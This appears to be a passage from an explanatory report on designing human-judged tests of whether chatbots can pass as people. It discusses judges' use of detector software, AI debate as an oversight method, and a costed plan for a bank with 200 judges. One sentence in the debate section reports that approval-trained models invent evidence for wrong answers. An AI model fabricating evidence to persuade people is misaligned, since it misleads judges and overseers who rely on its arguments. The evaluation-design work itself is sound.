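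These results are for software working alone, on articles and with models from 2024. They don't show whether judges would use the software well, since a judge might ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one. To find out, an evaluator could give the tool to a random half of the judges and include some cases it is known to get wrong. The evaluator would also have to change the claim made from the test, because judges who consult a detector no longer represent customers who don't have one.

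Debate is a more ambitious proposal. Two AI models argue for opposite answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a person decides between them. In a Turing test, one model would argue that the witness was human and the other that it was a machine, both quoting from the transcript. Proponents hope that people can recognise a good objection they would not have thought of themselves.

Debate seems more promising for factual answers than for imitation. A judge can check whether a quotation supports a claim about a medicine, but has no obvious way to check a claim that humans rarely write a certain kind of sentence. The more persuasive model may also win whether or not it is right, since models trained on human approval have learned to invent evidence for wrong answers. None of the imitation tests described here used debate, so for now the case for using it in them rests on argument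 alone.

### A plan for 200 judges

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a chatbot with a persona prompt could pass as a person, both to its customers and to people who are good at spotting machines. It needs 100 lay judges drawn from its customers, half of them under 50 and half 50 or over, and 100 skilled judges who have passed the 20-case test. If about one game in eight goes wrong, as in Temtsin and colleagues' study, the bank should recruit about 230 people to end up with 200.

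Before the test, the bank files the claim, the strata and a margin of 10 points, so accuracy between 40% and 60% will count as a match. The developer freezes the model and deposits the prompt with a list of every variant tried. None of the judges helped choose the prompt.

Each judge plays five 15-minute three-party games in random order. Three are against the chatbot, one is against ELIZA and one is against a current model with a plain prompt. Judges get no feedback until the end. That gives 300 verdicts on the chatbot from each group, but three verdicts from one person aren't independent. If the correlation between them is 0.2, they are worth about as much as

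300 / (1 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 214 independent verdicts

which is roughly what a margin of 10 points requires. On that assumption, and using 90% confidence intervals, the result for each group falls into one of four classes:

- Spotted: at least 167 of the 300 verdicts are right.
- Matched: between 137 and 163 are right.
- Reversed: at most 133 are right, so judges tend to take the machine for the human.
- Unclear: anything in between.

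The games take 250 hours of judges' time and 250 hours of human witnesses' time. At $30 an hour for skilled judges and $15 for everyone else, with a $2 bonus for the judge and the witness in each game the judge gets right, that costs at most about $13,400. Screening might add $5,000 if half of the applicants are skilled, but $20,000 if only one in ten is, so advertising to editors rather than the general public saves money.

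The two baseline games come first in the analysis. If a group can't tell ELIZA from a person, the bank should discard its verdicts and find out what went wrong. If it recognises ELIZA but not the plain-prompt model, a match shows that the chatbot can deceive people like these and very little about how well it imitates a human. Otherwise, the nine clear combinations support these claims:

| Lay judges | Skilled judges | What the bank may claim |
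|---|---|---|
| Spotted | Spotted | Both groups can usually or sometimes detect the chatbot, depending on the score. It is distinguishable from a human. |
| Matched | Spotted | Customers can't tell, but skilled people can. The chatbot is a danger to customers and is still distinguishable. |
| Reversed | Spotted | As above, and customers hold a false belief about machines that training might correct. |
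| Matched | Matched | Neither group can tell to within 10 points, in 15 minutes. Better judges may yet succeed. |
| Reversed | Matched | Customers find the chatbot more human than people. Skilled judges avoid that mistake but can't identify it. |
| Matched | Reversed | Customers can't tell. The skilled judges share a misleading clue, so a difference exists. |
| Reversed | Reversed | The chatbot deceives both groups, but it is not indistinguishable, because both respond to a difference. |
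| Spotted | Matched | The chatbot is distinguishable. The admission test probably selected the wrong skill. |
| Spotted | Reversed | As above, and the skilled judges may be relying on a clue that worked on older models. |

If the result is unclear, the bank can't make a claim about that group and would need to run a new test with more judges. It shouldn't simply add games until the total passes a threshold, because with enough attempts that will eventually happen by chance.

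Even a perfect imitation would have only about an 80% chance of a match with each group of judges, and so about a 64% chance of a match with both. If skilled judges were really right 60% of the time, the plan would class the chatbot as spotted about nine times in ten. The two age groups have only 150 verdicts each, which is too few to establish a match in either but enough to reveal a gap as large as LLaMA's 19 points about four times in five.
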